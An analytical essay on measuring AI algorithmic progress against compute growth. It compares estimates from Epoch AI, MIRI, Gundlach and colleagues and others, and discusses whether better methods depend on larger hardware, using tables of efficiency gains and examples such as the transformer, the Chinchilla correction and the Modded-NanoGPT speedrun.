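where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α determines how sharply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit stronger gets 73%. Models that took different tests can then share one scale, as long as enough other models took both. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

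Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* summarizes research that compared models' capabilities with estimates of their training compute. It reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year. The capability measure covers more of what people want from AI than loss does, but it reduces each model to a single number, which hides differences in what models are good at. For example, some Claude models did better than expected on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected on the image benchmark.

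The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, reported a much faster rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several levels of capability, the paper takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their compute over time. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold saving in compute each year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives about 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected about 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

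A reader of the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Many people believed their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach some level wasted most of its compute, the next one can look much more efficient without any new discovery. The objection is right about the highest figure, but the levels that don't include these models still show savings of 16- to 26-fold a year.

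Catching up is also easier than leading. A follower knows the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can sometimes train on the output of a stronger model. The rate at which followers reduce their costs is therefore a bad estimate of how fast the leaders' methods improve.

| Estimate | How the researchers made it | Yearly saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Trained later image networks to AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold |
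| Erdil and Besiroglu | Fitted a formula to published image results | 2.5-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Fitted a formula to published language-model results | 2.5- to 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated from small experiments to 10²³ FLOP | 2.2-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Compared combined benchmark scores with training compute | 6-fold |
| MIRI | Tracked the most efficient model at each level of capability | 16- to 60-fold |

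The two estimates from training networks under controlled conditions are the lowest. Estimates from comparing other people's finished models are much higher, partly because they include improvements that the experiments left out. For example, Gundlach and colleagues tested six individual changes to the transformer. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists many newer techniques that they did not test, such as DeepSeek-V3's use of 256 specialised sub-networks, only eight of which process each token. Together, these techniques may still add only a small gain.

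### Why the estimates disagree

Few developers publish their training compute, so analysts often have to estimate it. Epoch AI's review of the evidence found estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Analysts who fit a line to only a handful of models can even get 30,000-fold. The review's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50.

Comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute avoids most of the statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. From such comparisons, Epoch AI inferred a gain of two- to fivefold a year. This supports a rate of several-fold a year, although developers may have trained newer models specifically for this kind of exam.

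Parker Whitfill identified a problem that more data would not necessarily fix. Some studies assume that all companies have equally good methods at a given time, but the companies that spend the most on compute may also employ the best researchers. Suppose one company has ten times the compute of another and methods that are three times as efficient, so its effective compute is thirty times as large. An analyst who assumes equal methods will attribute the company's whole advantage to its tenfold lead in compute, and so overestimate what compute achieves. If methods then improve threefold in a year, the analyst will measure only about a twofold gain.

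The error is in the opposite direction if small companies use better methods to compensate for having less compute. Epoch AI's reviewer, who had made the assumption in an earlier paper, accepted that progress might be as much as nine times slower than that paper had estimated.

The evidence also has a gap for training after pretraining, because developers have published too little about how much compute it takes. This gap matters most for recent models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. A study of pretraining alone would have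 missed nearly all of that progress. But reinforcement learning uses compute too, so the progress isn't all due to better methods.

Progress in pretraining then sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Capability scores did not speed up nearly as much. OpenAI plotted the losses against dates, and Raschka said he would still like to see them plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs. Some of it may also be an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI measured the loss on only a small amount of text.

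### How much of the gain is better data?

An improvement of tenfold a year seems too large for the known changes in network design to explain. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Both are transformers, but at tenfold a year the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient.

Millidge attributes much of the difference to training data. Early language models learned from raw web pages. Developers now filter the text heavily, choose how much of each kind to include, and add synthetic data written by other models. They also pay a lot for data. Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. This spending shows that companies value better data, but not how much compute it saves them.

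Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the saving. They collected a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. The oldest combination used the GPT-2 recipe and about 9 billion tokens of text like GPT-2's training data. The newest collections were far larger, and their makers had trained separate programs to recognise text that would help a model learn. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because models trained on different text are hard to compare by loss.

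At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and better models as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to the equivalent of about 44 times the compute over six years, or 1.9 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, better data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

This is the best direct evidence for Millidge's view, but Patel and Han give good reasons not to apply the ratio to frontier models. Small models can absorb little, so the quality of their training text matters a great deal. Large models can also learn from mediocre text, and if developers filter too strictly, they run out of text and have to repeat it, which makes the model worse. Many improvements in network design also let developers use more compute by keeping training stable and affordable as models grew, a benefit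 that a small experiment can't detect.

The data explanation also makes it harder to separate the contribution of hardware from that of ideas. Developers find out which text works by training models on it, and they produce synthetic text by running other models. Both take compute that isn't counted in the total for the final training run. An analyst who sees only the finished model will classify the whole gain as algorithmic progress.

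### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses on 4 December 2026. 机器之心 reports losses of 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, so a model's total training compute was now a much poorer guide to its ability than its loss was. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

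McCandlish made the same disclosure on X, adding that people tended to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models took. According to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to more efficient training, which lets a model reach a higher level with the same compute or less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that McCandlish later confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning. If they had covered only pretraining, a small total could have left out a very large later stage.

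Outside estimates put the compute used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A Claude model of 2026 that stayed below 10²⁶ used at most five times as much. As a rough calculation, if methods improved sixfold a year for three years, they contributed a gain of about 216-fold, and compute supplied at most 23% of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. If methods improved only threefold a year, compute's share was at most a third. Both shares are well below the 54% calculated from the data Crox used to check Cotra's forecast.

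Overestimates of compute also distort the earlier studies. If a model used a quarter of the compute that analysts assumed, its methods were four times as efficient as they thought. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models each took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, he halved his estimate of the hardware, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to about 25,000. He suggested that part of the remaining difference arose because Anthropic may have used more precise arithmetic, which gets fewer operations out of the same chip. Even a correct count of operations is therefore an imperfect measure of how much hardware a model needed.

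Nesov thinks the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Other companies have trained larger models than Anthropic's typical ones. *AI in 2025* puts Grok 4 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁶, and says that models with apparently smaller pretraining runs and better later training surpassed both. It attributes this mainly to the cost of running such large models rather than to a failure of the scaling laws.

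Kaplan also made the disclosure while arguing against Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based mainly on pretraining loss, and Anthropic had been asking for laws that apply to models above 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. Anthropic knows its own training totals, so there is little reason to doubt the disclosure. But it did not publish a figure for each model, so outsiders can't use "below 10²⁶" to calculate how fast its methods improved.

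The claim that methods dominated applies to a few years in which the compute per model grew slowly. When compute hardly changes, methods will account for most of the progress, even if compute is essential. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 200 million times as much compute as AlexNet's did, and nobody has shown that the methods of 2026 could produce a capable language model with roughly the compute AlexNet used.

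A cheaper training run also doesn't mean that the company needed less compute to develop the model. Kaplan still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心's explanation is that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning require large amounts of it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To choose its methods and data, it first ran 2,000 experiments of 10²³ FLOP each and 20 larger trials of 10²⁵ FLOP each. Together these used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the compute of the final run. A competitor who learned the results could train the same model with a sixth of the compute the first company used in total.

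## Do better methods appear because computing power grows?

In 2013 Robin Hanson pointed out that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and that algorithms seemed to have improved at a comparable rate, well within a factor of two. Chips are made by a few huge companies with large, closely coordinated research teams, while algorithms come mostly from many small groups that watch and copy one another and concentrate on their own type of problem. Hanson thought such different processes were unlikely to keep pace by accident, so he looked for a shared cause.

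He relied on Grace's early results for chess, Go, solvers and physics simulations, which made the coincidence look closer than it is. Sherry and Thompson later chose their algorithms from textbooks, and found that about half of the families had hardly improved while others had improved much faster than hardware. But better methods and better hardware contributed similar amounts in several of the fields people worked on hardest, and that still needs explaining.

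### Why might methods keep pace with machines?

Hanson favoured the explanation that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but slow computers make most of them hard to explore. Faster machines let researchers try more ideas, and some of these beat the old methods. Tadepalli describes AI research in the same way. Hanson concluded that if this is the main reason for progress, a government that wants better algorithms should subsidise hardware research, because the algorithms will follow a little later.

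He soon added another possibility, that people already know better methods but don't benefit from them on small machines. Suppose an old method takes n² steps to process n items and a newer one takes 1,000 × n. For 100 items, the old method needs 10,000 steps and the newer one 100,000. For 10,000 items, the old method needs 100 million steps and the newer one only 10 million. Programmers will switch once their computers can handle more than 1,000 items, and anyone measuring the speed of their programs will record algorithmic progress, even though the newer method was already known.

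In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI, used both explanations to argue that compute is the most important driver of AI progress. He observed that if better methods came purely from theoretical insights, there would be no reason for them to improve at the same rate as hardware. The similar rates would be expected if hardware determines which ideas people can test, or which known ideas are worth using. He called his conclusion speculative and recommended adopting it only tentatively.

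One reader replied that something else could be driving progress in both methods and machines, such as economic growth, how fast researchers learn from each other, or how long people take to adopt new technology. Barnett answered that a cause this general should have made other technologies improve just as fast, which hasn't happened. That is a good reply to those examples, but it doesn't rule out a cause specific to computing. Demand for computers funds both chip factories and programmers, so methods and machines could both improve quickly without either causing the other.

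The same reader questioned the comparison with flight, which Moravec had used in 1976 to argue that enough power makes up for poor designs. Aeroplanes appeared soon after engines became powerful enough, which explains why somebody succeeded around 1903. But the Wright brothers succeeded first because they understood flight better than several inventors who had concentrated on engine power.

### Serial and parallel programs

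A serial program carries out its steps one after another, so it needs a faster processor to run faster, while a parallel program can divide its work among many processors. By 2013 individual processors were improving slowly, but manufacturers were still putting more of them into each computer. Hanson's explanation therefore led him to expect parallel algorithms to keep improving as before and serial ones to improve more slowly. He also expected progress in parallel algorithms to slow whenever progress in parallel hardware did.

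The history of language models fits the idea that better methods appear because computing power grows, though this evidence is indirect. An LSTM has to read a thousand tokens in a thousand successive steps, while a transformer can process them all at once during training. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, consider this the transformer's key benefit. Transformers replaced LSTMs while parallel hardware was improving faster than serial hardware.

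The evidence from solvers, which did most of their work serially in these tests, is mixed. In linear programming, hardware and methods each brought a speed-up of about 64% a year from 1987 to 2001, but from 2001 to 2020 hardware brought only about 17% a year and methods 12%. Both slowed together, as Hanson would expect, but the figures come from separate studies with different test problems, and linear programming may have had fewer improvements left to find. In integer programming, methods brought a speed-up of about 23% a year over the later period, outpacing the processors they ran on despite the slow growth in serial speed.

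### Removing the improvements one by one

Neural networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can train old and new designs at several sizes. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain why the compute needed to reach a given language-model loss fell by an estimated factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

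| Modern component | What it does | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | Sets a separate step size for each weight | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the network how far apart two tokens are | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU units instead of GeLU | Let one signal control how much of another passes through | 1.17-fold |
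| A simpler normalisation formula | Leaves out one step of the usual calculation | 1.09-fold |
| A different learning-rate schedule | Changes the step size as training proceeds | Less than 1.05-fold |

The compute savings measured for separate improvements do not multiply when the improvements are combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with older units, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate savings had multiplied, it would have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T because it does not suit the other parts, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

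At this small scale, all the changes from the LSTM to the modern transformer together cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Including published estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, such as better data, raises the total they could account for to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is still roughly 290 times larger. They suspected that some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

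### The LSTM and the transformer at several sizes

To check this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They then subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the part that no model can avoid, and fitted a curve to the best results. With C as the training compute in FLOP, the fits are

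transformer: avoidable loss = 86.2 ÷ C^0.093

LSTM: avoidable loss = 39.7 ÷ C^0.067.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as the target loss falls, because their scaling exponents differ. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times the compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times with an LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 77-fold advantage at the compute budgets of 2017, when Google introduced the transformer.

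The modern and retro transformers had almost the same exponent (0.093 and 0.089), so the refinements made after 2017 brought similar savings at every size tested. The same was true of the choice of optimiser.

### The Chinchilla correction

Chinchilla rebalancing also matters more in large runs, but for a different reason. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to enlarge the model. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022, recommending that model size and training text increase about equally. The two recommendations therefore diverge further as compute grows. Later researchers traced the original error to experiments with small models, a count that left out some parameters, and a warm-up period of the same length for every run.

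The two rules nearly agree for small compute budgets but diverge as budgets grow. At 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens of text, while Hoffmann's formula gives 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute that Kaplan's rule wastes. At 10²⁰ FLOP, switching to Hoffmann's formula gives the same loss with about a fifth less compute. Switching cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and by a factor of about seven at 10²³.

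Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests two reasons why nobody corrected the rule sooner. The error made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. Growing compute plausibly helped in both of the ways Hanson described, by making the correction worth having and by making possible the experiments that revealed the error. The correction itself was a simple idea that anyone could have proposed in 2020.

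### One invention that looks like years of progress

In the latest version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a typical 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by a further factor of 3.7, and all other changes by about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the gain (72% and 16%, respectively). At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that hardware would bring in a decade if its performance doubled every two years.

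This affects how one should read the yearly rates of algorithmic progress that researchers report. Suppose a developer switches from LSTMs to transformers in year 0, when the transformer saves tenfold, and never changes methods again. The developer only increases its training compute, tenfold every two years. To get the same loss from both designs, the compute an LSTM needs has to grow as the transformer's compute raised to the power

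0.093 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 1.39.

So every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute means a 24-fold increase in what an LSTM would need.

| Year | Transformer's compute | Compute an LSTM would need | Apparent saving from better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10-fold |
| 2 | 10 | 240 | 24-fold |
| 4 | 100 | 6,000 | 60-fold |
| 6 | 1,000 | 146,000 | 146-fold |

Comparing each model with an LSTM shows methods improving by about 56% a year for six years, while comparing each with the transformer of year 0 shows no improvement. Both results are correct, because the steady progress in the table comes from one invention, the transformer, and a growing budget.

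Byrnes thinks this explains much of the fast progress that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found. He guesses that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the learning algorithm have cut the computing power needed by perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts better data, longer inputs and more efficient use of chips separately. He says he is not an expert on training language models, and his first estimate was only three- to fivefold, which he raised after readers pointed out techniques he had missed.

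Companies may not be misled in this way. Davidson guesses that they measure progress every few months against their own recent methods, not against an LSTM. In the example, a developer who did this would see a large gain in year 0 and none afterwards.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 3,360-fold figure depends on extending the curves across about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the estimated saving. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total saving ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17-fold to over two million-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain in each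 case, so that conclusion is much more reliable than the total.

The exponents also depend on the text and on how researchers divide it into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 for transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093. By Hoffmann's formula, halving the avoidable loss therefore takes only about 90 times the compute. Nobody has measured how much the LSTM's exponent would change under Hoffmann's conditions.

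The comparison also relies on a single version of the LSTM, with one layer. That choice was reasonable, because a two-layer version did worse at every size tested, but large LSTMs might still benefit from more layers or better tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and put far less effort into large LSTMs. If part of the gap comes from that difference in effort, the transformer's advantage is smaller than the comparison suggests.

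Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of better data, and their study ends in 2023, before developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. The 88% therefore covers two changes in pretraining methods over one decade and is not an estimate of how much of AI's overall progress depends on scale.

### Which methods need large computers?

Sanderson and colleagues classified seven improvements as compute-dependent or compute-independent, using published results and their own experiments. They estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for translation 20- to 50-fold in 2017. One of the original transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, compared with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for the best earlier system. The compute-independent improvements they identified, such as rotary position encoding, each cut the compute needed less than twofold.

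They then trained two sizes of a small GPT-2-style network. Several of the methods change attention, the part of a transformer in which each token draws on the tokens before it. Sparse attention limits each token to some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shares stored information to save memory. FlashAttention does the ordinary calculation in an order that suits a GPU's memory. A gain below 1 means the method wasted compute.

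| Method | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query and sparse attention did less harm in the larger network, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But the supposedly compute-independent methods lost much of their advantage, which they should have kept. The networks differed in size by only about a factor of two, and every run stopped after 50,000 steps, long before the networks had finished learning. The figure for sparse attention in the larger network is also hard to interpret, because that network ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the study's own definition should have given a gain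 above 1. The experiment shows that a method's benefit can change with network size, but it is weak evidence for sorting methods into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones.

Other work suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understated how much scale matters. They assumed that mixture-of-experts designs, in which only a few of many specialised sub-networks process each token, reduce the compute needed twofold at every size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the saving grew with compute. Their estimates differ widely, with one finding a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰. Filtering training data may instead help small models most and large ones little or not at all.

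Forethought's article also describes how larger computers could make discoveries easier. If a method saves 10% of the computation in a small experiment, the effects of tuning can easily hide the benefit. If it cuts computation a hundredfold in a large experiment, even a poor implementation will beat a carefully tuned alternative. On this view, if nobody had invented the transformer earlier, somebody would almost certainly discover it in 2026, because even a bad implementation would obviously outperform an LSTM.

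That makes access to large computers valuable for research, but researchers may not need to run their experiments at full size. Davidson has argued that they can test a method in several small runs and extrapolate, and that progress has not slowed although few organisations can afford the largest runs. Henry Josephson, who worked on the study with Sanderson, replied in Epoch AI's newsletter that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most outsiders can afford. Both can be right, because the experiments that reveal a good method may be much smaller than the final training run and still grow from year to year. However, Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that about half of the inventions he catalogued would have been possible with eight H100s.

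### Did researchers find what they were looking for?

The best methods may favour large computers because researchers wanted methods for large computers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raise this possibility in an appendix. They accept that Gundlach and colleagues have refuted the usual assumption that a better method multiplies the value of every training run by the same amount. As an extreme alternative, they consider the formula

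capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute, A is the quality of the methods, and min(A, T) means whichever is smaller. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 achieves nothing until the developer gets more compute. If AI really worked like this, better ideas would soon stop helping anyone whose hardware had stopped growing.

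But Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies expected their budgets to grow, so they had good reason to look for methods that would work well later and little reason to look for the best way to use a small, fixed amount of compute. If hardware stopped growing, researchers might find methods that got much more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already try to do. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors look for whatever their circumstances make most valuable.

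People who do work on small targets have made large gains. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and attribute this to algorithmic progress. Byrnes examined a similar case, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes guesses that this roughly 600-fold saving is the product of four gains: sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from more efficient use of the chips and eightfold from better data.

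Excluding the gains from cheaper hardware, that is still about 100-fold in seven years for a model of fixed ability. This supports the idea that researchers can make a lot of progress at small scale when they try. It doesn't show that they could have done so without large computers, because makers of recent training data often select it using capable language models, which had to be trained first.

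### If compute alone drives methods

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what would follow if experiments were the only thing limiting better methods. They measure AI's ability by its time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that AI agents complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. They assume that it depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, A, and that methods improve according to

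growth of A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where "growth" is the amount added to A in a year and E is the compute used for experiments. A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as methods get better, and λ determines how much more progress extra experiments bring.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. For that rate to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ, so over time

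growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E.

Methods then improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If experimental and training compute grow together, halving their growth rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whether better methods depend on compute makes a large difference to forecasts. Suppose compute and methods each improve fourfold a year, so that effective compute grows 16-fold. If compute growth slows to twofold a year while methods keep improving fourfold, effective compute still grows eightfold. If methods depend on compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, their improvement also slows to twofold, and effective compute grows only fourfold. Using OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows in about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033. Extending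 the old trend gives 2029.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of their model with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family use the same methods but different amounts of compute. A single slope relating log compute to log time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after they corrected for inefficient choices of model size. The result supports their assumption about how ability rises with compute when methods stay the same. It cannot show where better methods come from, and they acknowledge that other models would fit it equally well.

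An appendix to the paper lets methods depend on the number of researchers as well as on compute. If the number of researchers grows as fast as compute, the forecasts hardly change. Successful companies bought more chips and hired more people at the same time, so the historical record cannot settle whether growing compute produced the better methods.

### What would separate the explanations?

Gundlach and colleagues give good evidence that the value of some methods, above all the transformer, depends on the compute available. They did not test whether more compute led anyone to invent the transformer, which is a separate claim that people often confuse with the first. Their loss curves would look the same whether the transformer's inventors thought of it because they had fast parallel chips, because Google employed many good researchers, or because they wanted a translation system that could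 use more chips.

A slowdown in compute would be more informative, because the explanations predict different results.

| Why methods improve | Training runs stop growing, but research compute keeps growing | All compute stops growing, but spending on researchers keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can test more ideas | Progress continues | Progress slows |
| Larger runs make more methods worthwhile | Progress slows | Progress slows |
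| Money and talent drive both methods and hardware | Progress continues | Progress continues |
| Researchers look for methods that suit their expected budgets | Progress continues, with more effort on small runs | Progress continues, with more effort on small runs |

Anthropic may recently have come close to the situation in the middle column. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If their training runs were hardly larger than those of earlier models, that counts against the idea that methods become useful only as training runs grow, at least over a year or two. This evidence fits the other three explanations equally well, because Anthropic also had a growing research budget and more help from AI.

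Moravec's account of AI's three decades at about 1 MIPS suggests the opposite, because more researchers running experiments of the same small size did not make up for the lack of larger ones. Yet backpropagation spread during those years, so people were finding important methods on slow machines, though they could not see how useful those methods would be on faster ones.

Since neural networks became dominant in the field, there has been no period in which compute stopped growing while companies kept hiring. Until that happens, or somebody deliberately runs a comparable experiment, nobody can say how much of the progress in methods would have happened without better hardware.

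## Could individuals on modest hardware find the important ideas?

The sufficiency claim relies on cheap machines giving thousands of people a chance to work on AI. Those people might try to find a new method, build the first system with a new ability, or repeat what a large company did years earlier. In 2012 a student built the world's best image-recognition system on two gaming cards. Since then, finding a method has come to take much less compute than building the first system that shows what the method can do. Google's researchers tested the transformer on one machine with eight processors, but training GPT-3 took thousands of times as much compute as all their published experiments.

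### The compute behind 36 inventions

Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 inventions used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. For each invention, he added up the operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

| Invention | Year | FLOP in the paper's experiments | Hardware, in H100 chips |
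|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits words into common pieces | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training memory over many chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | Unknown |

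About half of the inventions took no more compute than training GPT-2. About half of those with known hardware took no more than eight H100s. Nine inventions needed almost no computation, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and a short test can confirm that they work. But some of these nine, including ZeRO, needed many chips because they are methods for large clusters and have to be tested on one.

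Only about 13 of the 36 inventions clearly stayed within both limits. Another 13 have no hardware figure, but ten of those took at least 10²² FLOP, which would take eight H100s at least five weeks. The 13 within both limits include some of the most important inventions, such as the transformer and FlashAttention. Five of them came from universities and eight from companies.

The transformer paper's experiments would now be cheap to repeat. A modern chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need

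4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) = 10⁵ seconds,

or about 28 hours, and would cost less than $100 to rent. That speed is realistic. An example run in Mintlify's guide to training a GPT-2-level model works out at about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for each of eight H100s. If someone had to try a hundred ideas of this size to find one that worked, the search would take nearly four months on one chip and cost about $8,000.

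Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each invention, and much of the work of confirming that a method still helps in large models. That confirmation can take more computation than the original experiments. The experiments in OpenAI's paper on training models to fill gaps in a text took about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10²² to check the method for itself. But researchers with fewer chips could need less computation than the totals suggest because, as Barnett points out, they would run smaller tests and abandon poor ideas sooner.

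Among inventions that took significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments nearly doubled annually. All eight inventions from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2, seven of them at least thirty times as much. If the trend continues, the typical invention of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The finding that half the inventions were cheap therefore describes the past decade better than it describes current research.

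### A race on eight chips

The public contest *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) gives more direct evidence of what people can find with eight H100s. It invites anyone to use them to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as fast as possible. Andrej Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2 reached that loss in 45 minutes.

| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's baseline |
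| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | A new optimiser, Muon |
| January 2025 | 2.9 minutes | Smaller batches of training text, after many other changes |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | An adjustable gate in the attention layers |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Hints from a lookup table |

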